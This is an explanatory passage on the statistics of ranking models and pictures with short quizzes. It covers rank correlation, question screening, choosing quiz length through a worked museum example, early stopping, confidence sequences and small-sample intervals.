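With ten questions from MMLU-Pro, tinyBenchmarks and random sampling had the same τ with the full ranking, but tinyBenchmarks could detect much smaller differences. This is possible because τ averages over all pairs, whatever their gaps. Suppose half the pairs in a ranking are 2 points apart and half are 10 points apart:

| | Correct at 2 points | Correct at 10 points | τ | Minimum detectable difference |
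|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz X | 60% | 80% | 0.40 | 10 points |
| Quiz Y | 65% | 75% | 0.40 | More than 10 points |

Both quizzes order 70% of pairs correctly, so they have the same τ. Only quiz X reaches 80% agreement on pairs with the wider gap. But quiz Y is better on the close pairs, so a low minimum detectable difference does not make a quiz better for every purpose.

τ can also differ between benchmarks when the minimum detectable difference is the same. With ten questions, Anchor Points had a minimum detectable difference of 6 points on both BIG-Bench Hard and GPQA, but its τ was 0.73 on BIG-Bench Hard and only 0.43 on GPQA. The models' scores ranged from 25% to 75% on BIG-Bench Hard and from 21% to 45% on GPQA, so many more pairs of models on BIG-Bench Hard were far enough apart for the quiz to order them.

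### Contrastive questions in QuizRank

QuizRank has no past answers to use in selecting questions, so Ji and Adar try to make each question useful when the model writes it, using what they call contrastive questions. The model receives descriptions of the subject and a look-alike, then lists the visible features unique to the subject, those unique to the look-alike, and those they share. It then writes questions with correct answers from the first list and wrong options from the second.

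Ji and Adar used contrastive questions for the 51 articles in which the look-alike had scored within two marks of a genuine picture. The genuine picture then won in 34 of these articles, tied in 16 and lost in one. This was a large improvement if the genuine picture had won all 38 of the other articles the first time, because the original results for these 51 would then have been 19 wins, 26 ties and 6 losses.

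Some of the gain may be due to chance, however. Ji and Adar chose these articles because the first quiz had given close results, and in some cases the genuine picture had probably scored low by chance. A second quiz of ordinary questions might also have produced more wins. Testing the same 51 articles with new ordinary questions would show how much of the gain came from the contrastive questions.

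Contrastive questions can also overlap, as they do in the gujia example. The genuine picture led by one mark on the ordinary questions and won four to zero on the contrastive ones. The correct answers to those four were that the pastry is half-moon shaped, looks like an empanada, has a single fold, and has a shape that mimics an empanada. The four questions test nearly the same thing, so four to zero is not much stronger evidence than one to zero.

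Such questions also rank the genuine pictures poorly. Any clear photograph of gujia shows the half-moon shape, so several good photographs would probably all get full marks. The contrastive quiz dropped the questions about color, texture and filling, which an encyclopedia reader may care about. It would make more sense to remove look-alikes with contrastive questions, then rank the remaining pictures with questions about a wider range of features.

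### Testing questions before using them

Another way to improve a new quiz is to try out more questions than it needs and keep those that separate the candidates best. Anand built one of the four question sets in the study of model judges this way. Five systems answered 71 trial questions, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 5. Anand kept the 38 questions on which the variance between systems was at least 1.0 and used 30 of them in the main study.

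In a pilot with 15 systems, this kind of screening raised the variance between systems from 0.0027 to 0.6958. Anand treats these figures as only a rough indication because the two sets of questions also differed in size. In the main study, the variance between systems was 0.456 for the screened questions and 0.044 for MT-Bench. The screened questions also produced more error, because questions that separate systems strongly do not all favor the same systems. Given the higher variance and the higher error, and ignoring the limit set by the judge, each screened question was worth about five MT-Bench questions.

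Choosing questions because they separate systems and then reporting that they do would be circular, so Anand made two checks. The improvement over MT-Bench was slightly larger with judges from Anthropic than with judges from OpenAI, the maker of GPT-4.1. This suggests that the screening did not simply pick questions suited to GPT-4.1. Anand also split the systems into random halves and ranked the questions by how well they separated the systems within each half. The two rankings had a correlation (ρ) of 0.76, so questions that worked for one half usually worked for the other.

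But the advantage disappeared among the best models. When Anand included only ten leading models, differences between systems made up 1.9% of the variance in scores on the screened questions, compared with 2.8% on MT-Bench and 15.7% on Arena-Hard. Screening had found questions that separate strong systems from weak ones, but these may not separate strong systems from each other. The trial should therefore use candidates about as close in quality as those in the final ranking.

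Screening can also narrow what a quiz measures. Anand wrote the trial questions to expose differences between systems, using requests with false premises, combinations of constraints, strict format rules, and facts or sums a judge could check. Anand states that these questions do not represent any real distribution of tasks. A model could do well on them and still be worse than others at the everyday writing most users want. In the David quiz, screening would remove the question about the material, although a reader may well want to know that the statue is bronze.

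A partial solution is to decide first how many questions each topic should have, and then choose the best ones within each topic. Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025) tested this in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, using texts for comparing translation systems. They chose equal numbers of texts from each domain, such as news and social media, and measured how well the resulting rankings agreed with those from all the texts. Agreement was 91.3% with random choice and 93.2% with their best method, which favors texts on which automatic scores rank the systems in the same order as on the whole collection.

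They also trained a model to predict how useful a text would be from its wording alone, before any system had translated it. The model scored 93.0%, nearly as high as the method that used the translations. It works only for texts similar to those in its training data, but it suits a new quiz better than methods that need past answers. A version for QuizRank could use the marks for Ji and Adar's 89 articles to learn which kinds of question tend to separate pictures. It could then choose among the questions for a new article, taking a fixed number for each visible feature.

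## Choosing the length of a quiz

The number of questions a quiz needs depends on how the ranking will be used. In the invented example below, 40 questions are enough to drop the two weakest of eight candidates, but picking the best takes about 195, and putting all eight in order takes about 350.

### A procedure in six steps

1. Decide what the ranking is for (dropping bad candidates, picking the best or ordering all of them), and set the smallest gap in true scores that would matter.
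2. Run a long pilot quiz on candidates like those in the final ranking, and ask each question at least twice.
3. Use the pilot to estimate the reliability, the gaps between candidates and the variation between runs.
4. Work out how many questions each of these requires, and take the largest number.
5. Check the ranking on questions that played no part in the plan.
6. Report the result with its uncertainty, and group the candidates that the quiz cannot separate.

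Step 1 needs a smallest gap because two candidates may be so nearly equal that no quiz of practical length could rank them. The gap also shows early on whether a plan is realistic. Sabr Research calculates that two models must be 33 points apart on a 30-question test, or 9 points apart on a 500-question one, for an 80% chance of a significant difference. These figures assume that the models' answers are independent and that each model gets about half of the questions right.

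The pilot questions in step 2 should come from many different sources. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems with many variants of each template. A model's score on 100 questions had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every question came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the questions came from only ten templates. Going from five variants per template to ten would lower the standard deviation by only about 2%. These figures describe one model's score, and in a ranking, the variation from difficulty shared by all models would cancel out. In QuizRank, the equivalent of a template is a visible feature of the subject.

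Qiu recommends a pilot with at least 15 sources. Earlier results, if they exist, can serve as the pilot. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, public results from three earlier systems were enough to predict the effect of using fewer sources for a typical new system, with a median error of 1%. A new pilot can require more answers than the quiz itself. The one for GSM-Symbolic took 2,560 answers, compared with 1,600 for the evaluation it was meant to plan, so it would be worthwhile only if used to plan several evaluations.

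If many candidates have already taken a large quiz, we can use their marks instead of the formulas in step 4. We look for the shortest random subset of its questions whose minimum detectable difference is no larger than the gap that matters. Yauney and colleagues suggest using at least 500 questions to compare models 2 points apart on MMLU-Pro.

Step 5 fails if the new questions are versions of the old ones. Qiu first divided the templates at random within each level of difficulty, then noticed that most of the pilot's original problems were also in the test set in an easier or harder version. Splitting by original problem, so that none appeared in both sets, left the main result unchanged but made one of the corrections look less effective.

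### One pilot and three decisions

Suppose a museum is choosing among eight language models to answer visitors' questions about its collection, and it doesn't care about differences of less than 5 points. It prepares 50 multiple-choice pilot questions, each about a different object, and asks every model each question twice. The answers are graded with an answer key instead of a judge, so the judge ceiling does not apply.

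| Model | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 86% | 72% | 70% | 65% | 61% | 58% | 36% | 24% |

The museum first estimates the variation between runs. Eight models and 50 questions make 400 pairs of answers, and in 48 of them (12%) one answer was right and the other wrong. For right-or-wrong marks, the variance between runs is half of this share, so σ_r² is 0.06.

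The museum next estimates the error from questions that suit particular models. It averages the two marks for each model on each question, then removes the model's overall average and the question's relative difficulty. It divides the sum of the squared remainders by (8 − 1)(50 − 1). Suppose this gives 0.13. Averaging two answers leaves half of σ_r² in that figure, so the variance specific to questions, σ_q², is 0.13 − 0.03 = 0.10. A question that each model answers once therefore has an error variance of 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.16.

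The observed scores have a variance of 0.0402, of which 0.13/50 = 0.0026 is error. This leaves 0.0376 for true differences. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a reliability of 0.9 would take 39 questions with one answer each.

The pilot measures the gaps less precisely. The difference between two models' pilot scores has a standard error of 7.2 points, and the leader's advantage is probably too large because luck helps a model to finish first. As a rough allowance, the museum subtracts one standard error from each gap, but it never plans for a gap below 5 points. It then applies the pair-ordering formula with a 95% chance of the correct order:

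| Decision | Hardest pair | Gap in pilot | Gap to plan for | Questions for that pair | Questions for a reliability of 0.9 | Length needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the weak models | F and G | 22 points | 14.8 points | 40 | 39 | 40 |
| Pick the best | A and B | 14 points | 6.8 points | 188 | 195 | 195 |
| Order all eight | B and C | 2 points | 5 points | 347 | 39 | 347 |

The pilot already has more than 40 questions, so the museum can drop G and H immediately. The true scores of the other six models are much closer together, with a variance of only about 0.0074, so picking the best of them with a reliability of 0.9 takes 195 questions, compared with 39 for all eight.

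The 95% applies to a single pair. The museum would need about 770 questions for a 95% chance of ordering all seven pairs of neighbors correctly, even if each pair were only 5 points apart. B and C might still come out in the wrong order if their true gap is as small as the pilot suggests.

### Reporting the result

Suppose the museum only needs to identify the best model. It prepares 200 new questions about other objects and asks each model, A to F, every question once. The difference between two scores now has a standard error of 4 points. If the usual 5% error rate is shared among the 15 pairs of models, two models must differ by at least 11.7 points to count as clearly different.

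| Model | Correct | Clearly better than | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | All the others | 1 |
| C | 73% | F | 2 to 5 |
| B | 71% | F | 2 to 5 |
| D | 65% | None | 2 to 6 |
| E | 62% | None | 2 to 6 |
| F | 56% | None | 4 to 6 |

A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models clearly ahead of it, and its worst is six minus the number clearly behind it. B and C have changed places since the pilot, as we would expect of two models this close. A's lead is just large enough to be clear. If A had led by 7 points, the museum could still have chosen it, but the report should state that the quiz did not separate it from the runner-up.

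*Don't Pass@k* gives neighboring models the same rank when the gap between them is small relative to its uncertainty. Even after 80 runs, its 20 models had only 11 to 14 distinct ranks on each of four mathematics tests. Shared ranks can hide real differences that ranges of possible ranks preserve. In the museum's results, each model from C to F is close to the next, so all five would share second place, although C is clearly better than F.

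*Don't Pass@k* also recommends declaring no winner when two models' intervals overlap. This rule is safe but stricter than testing the difference directly. If two independent scores have equal standard errors, their 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the scores differ by 3.9 standard errors, while a direct test requires a difference of 2.8.

Besides the scores and ranks, a report should give:

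- the number of questions (n) and candidates (K)
- the number of ties and the rule for handling them
- the answerer or judge, and the number of runs
- an interval for each gap that affects the decision
- for any rank correlation, the reference ranking and the number of questions it shares with the quiz
- the rule for stopping, if the length was not fixed in advance

### New questions or repeated answers

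A fixed budget can buy more questions or more answers to each question. Suppose a question costs c_q to make, and one round of answers to it from all the candidates costs c_a. With n questions and r answers per question,

cost = n(c_q + r c_a)

error variance = (σ_q² + σ_r²/r)/n

Multiplying the two removes n and leaves a quantity to make as small as possible:

(c_q + r c_a)(σ_q² + σ_r²/r) = c_q σ_q² + c_a σ_r² + r c_a σ_q² + c_q σ_r²/r

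Only the last two terms depend on r. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

r = √(c_q σ_r² / (c_a σ_q²))

Repeating questions is more useful when questions are expensive or answers vary a lot between runs. Since r must be a whole number, getting a second answer to each question is worthwhile only if c_q/c_a is above 2σ_q²/σ_r². With the museum's figures, this means a question has to cost more than 3.3 times as much as a round of answers.

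Suppose the six remaining models cost 6 cents per round. If staff write the questions at $2 each, the formula gives 4.5 answers per question. If a language model writes them for 2 cents, it gives 0.45, which in practice means one answer. The two plans below have almost exactly the same error variance:

| Cost of making a question | 200 questions, one answer each | 144 questions, four answers each |
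|---|---|---|
| $2 | $412 | $323 |
| 2 cents | $16 | $37 |

If new questions are easy to produce, adding them is better than repeating old ones. Each new question reduces both the error from the choice of questions and the variation between runs, while a repeated answer reduces only the latter. With 400 answers from each model, the standard error of the difference between two models is 2.8 points for 400 questions asked once each and 4.8 points for 100 questions asked four times each.

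Messing found the same pattern on a pool of 200 MMLU questions. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a pilot-based plan that used new questions first and then new wordings of the instructions. A plan that asked each question only once could not improve after using all 200 questions, and at larger budgets it had about twice the error of the plan with new wordings. These errors are for single models' scores, so the benefit for a ranking could differ.

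Repeating a quiz becomes worthwhile sooner when variation between runs is the larger source of error, which Wang found is often the case. Repeats also matter when the questions are fixed and the candidates are closely matched. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) compared the ranking from each of 20 runs on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the ranking from all 20 runs combined. Nine of the single-run rankings differed from the combined ranking, and every reversal was among the same three closely matched models.

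### Stopping early

Asking the questions in batches allows testers to drop weak models early, but ordinary 95% confidence intervals are too narrow if testers check the results repeatedly. If two models are equally good, checking after each of five equal batches raises the chance of finding a false difference from 5% to about 14%.

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) corrects for repeated looks at the results with a method from clinical trials. The evaluator fixes the number of looks in advance and uses the same stricter threshold at each. For five looks, this Pocock threshold is 2.41 standard errors, instead of the 1.96 used for a single look.

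The museum could have used this method for its 200 questions, in five batches of 40. The best model has five rivals, so the museum allows a 1% error rate for each, which raises the threshold to 2.99 standard errors. It drops a model as soon as another is that far ahead on the same questions. If the scores had stayed at their final values throughout, the quiz would have gone like this:

| Questions so far | Lead needed to drop a model | Models dropped |
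|---|---|---|
| 40 | 26.7 points | F |
| 80 | 18.9 points | D and E |
| 120 | 15.4 points | None |
| 160 | 13.4 points | B |
| 200 | 11.9 points | C |

The six models would have given 760 answers instead of 1,200, and the chance of ever dropping the best model would have stayed below 5%.

The museum also needs a rule for ending the quiz when two models are nearly equal. Arviv and colleagues suggest stopping when the interval for the difference contains only differences too small to matter. Even when the models are equal, it takes about 490 questions for an ordinary interval to fit within 5 points of zero.

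Stopping early can save more when the aim is a rough score for a single model. On a leaderboard of 206 vision-language models, Arviv and colleagues could stop after about a fifth of the examples if they accepted an interval of 2.5 points either way. They left out the correction for the number of pairs compared, so anyone using their method to rank several models has to add it.

Some methods allow the results to be checked any number of times as questions are added. They use confidence sequences, which are intervals that stay valid at every sample size at once. An ordinary interval has its stated coverage only at a number of questions chosen in advance, as *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) extends confidence sequences to whole rankings using imaginary bets.

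To test the claim that A is better than B, a gambler starts with 1 unit and bets a fixed share of the current total, such as a quarter, on A at each question. The total grows by a quarter when only A is right, shrinks by a quarter when only B is right, and otherwise stays the same. If A is no better than B, the total cannot grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore check the total after every question and accept the claim once it reaches 20.

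After 30 questions that only A got right and 10 that only B got right, the gambler would have about 45 units. This is enough for a single claim chosen in advance. But with six models, there are 30 such claims, and a simple correction raises the target to 600 units. The full method averages several stake sizes and rules out whole orderings of the models, so it sometimes needs less evidence than this correction requires.

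Khosravi and Huo simulated six equally good models and checked the results 200 times. Ordinary rank intervals made at least one false claim in 30% to 51% of the simulations, depending on the test, while their method did so in 1.6%. They also used the answers of 395 real models to identify the top three on MMLU. Stopping each model's evaluation once it was clear whether that model was in the top three took 6.2% of the full evaluation. For the 20 best models, it took 31%, because a larger share of them were close to the cutoff.

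### Giving more questions to the leaders

Best-arm methods use a fixed total number of questions to find the best model. One of the simplest, sequential halving, asks every model a few questions, drops the worse half and repeats with the rest. *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (2026) starts with 5 to 25 questions per model. It warns that the standard version gives each model its own random questions, so differences in question difficulty no longer cancel out when models are compared. All models should take the questions in the same order.

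Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, keep all the candidates but give more questions to the leaders. In one version, a system's chance of getting the next question is inversely proportional to its current rank. They replayed 37 human evaluations of translation systems and measured agreement with the final ranking using a τ that gives most weight to the top places. The average τ was 0.951 with sampling by rank and 0.924 with equal numbers of questions.

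When the easiest texts came first, however, sampling by rank scored only 0.849, worse than the 0.873 for equal numbers. The leaders had moved on to harder texts, which lowered their averages. Correcting for each text's estimated difficulty raised the score to 0.903. The organizers of the 2026 WMT translation competition have already used this kind of sampling with human raters.

Predicting a model's marks on questions it has not yet answered can further reduce the number of answers needed. Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano (2026) do this in *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization*, using the model's real answers to correct any bias in the predictions. Their method needed up to 46% fewer answers than a standard best-arm method to identify the best model 95% of the time.

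All of these methods save effort by measuring the weaker candidates less precisely, so they suit the museum's search for one model but not a ranking in which the lower places matter.

### Why an unchanged order is not a safe stopping rule

After 40 runs, a ranking that has been steady for the last 20 may still change at run 41, so steadiness alone is not a good reason to stop. *Don't Pass@k* measures convergence@n, the smallest number of runs after which the ranking matches the one from all 80 runs and never changes again. This number can't be used to decide when to stop, because it depends on the later runs.

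The ranking sometimes changed late in a sequence of runs. On one test, it converged after 27 runs on average but took 68 in the worst resampled sequence. The worst cases on two other tests took 75 and 78 runs. On a fourth test, the ranking in the worst case had not settled by run 80.

A ranking that stays the same over many questions is also weak evidence of a real difference, because the lead changes rarely even between equal candidates. In a long quiz, whichever of two equal candidates leads at the halfway point has about an even chance of staying ahead for the whole second half. Someone who declared a winner once the order had held while the quiz doubled in length would therefore be wrong about half the time if the candidates were equal.

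A ranking can stop changing and still be wrong. *Don't Pass@k* simulated two models with true scores of 60.8% and 62.1% on a 30-question test. After 80 runs, the better model was ahead in only 84% of simulations, and it took about 199 runs to give it a 95% chance of being ahead. A safe stopping rule has to use the size of the gap between the scores and the uncertainty in that gap, which can't be inferred from an unchanged order.

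### Intervals for very short quizzes

The usual 95% interval for a score is the share of correct answers, p, plus or minus 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of questions. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent marks are approximately normal. With few questions it can give absurd results, such as an interval from 100% to 100% for a picture that scores five out of five.

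Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this interval on simulated quizzes of 3 to 100 questions. It was too narrow at every length, and even with 100 questions the 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either of two replacements. The Wilson interval is

(p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95%. The Bayesian interval starts by treating every true score from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After s correct answers out of n, the true score has a Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s) distribution, and the interval covers its middle 95%. Standard statistical software can compute both.

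| Correct answers | Usual interval | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 17% to 103% | 23% to 88% | 22% to 88% |
| 4 of 5 | 45% to 115% | 38% to 96% | 36% to 96% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% to 100% | 57% to 100% | 54% to 100% |

These intervals describe one candidate's score. To compare two candidates, we can count only the questions that exactly one of them got right. In the marks that Ji and Adar print for gujia, two such questions favored the gujia picture and one favored the look-alike. If we start with no preference, the long-run share of such questions that favor the gujia picture has a Beta(3, 2) distribution. This gives a 69% probability that the gujia picture is truly better, so a lead of three to two is weak evidence.

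All these calculations assume that the questions are independent. If several questions concern the same passage or feature, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model that accounts for this grouping. It was the only method they tested that gave correct intervals for small quizzes of this kind.

### When the text supports only a few questions

A short encyclopedia article may describe only eight visible features, so an editor could not follow a plan for 200 questions. The editor first has to decide whether those eight features are a sample or the whole subject. If the editor wants the picture that shows the most of what the article describes, they are the whole subject, and a quiz about all eight has no error from the choice of features. A quiz about six of them has a quarter of the sampling variance that the usual formula gives, because the variance is multiplied by 1 − n/N, where n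 is the number of features in the quiz and N is the number available. Qiu found that without similar corrections, predictions of how much a score's standard deviation would grow were off by 13% to 35%.

Once the quiz asks about every feature, only repeated answers can reduce the remaining errors in answering. With eight questions and the museum's σ_r² of 0.06, the difference between two pictures has a standard error of 12 points after one run and 5.5 after five. Adding a second answerer would also reduce the effect of the first one's bias toward particular pictures.

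If the article leaves out features that readers care about, a complete quiz on its text will leave them out too. The editor can add descriptions from other sources, such as a museum catalog or a longer article in another language, and generate more questions from those.

Sometimes an article is better served by more than one picture. Ji and Adar point out that QuizRank can keep each picture's mark on every question and look for sets of pictures that work well together. In the David example, photograph A answers every question except the one about the object underfoot, which photograph B shows. An article with room for both would cover all five questions, and the editor would not need to know which is better.
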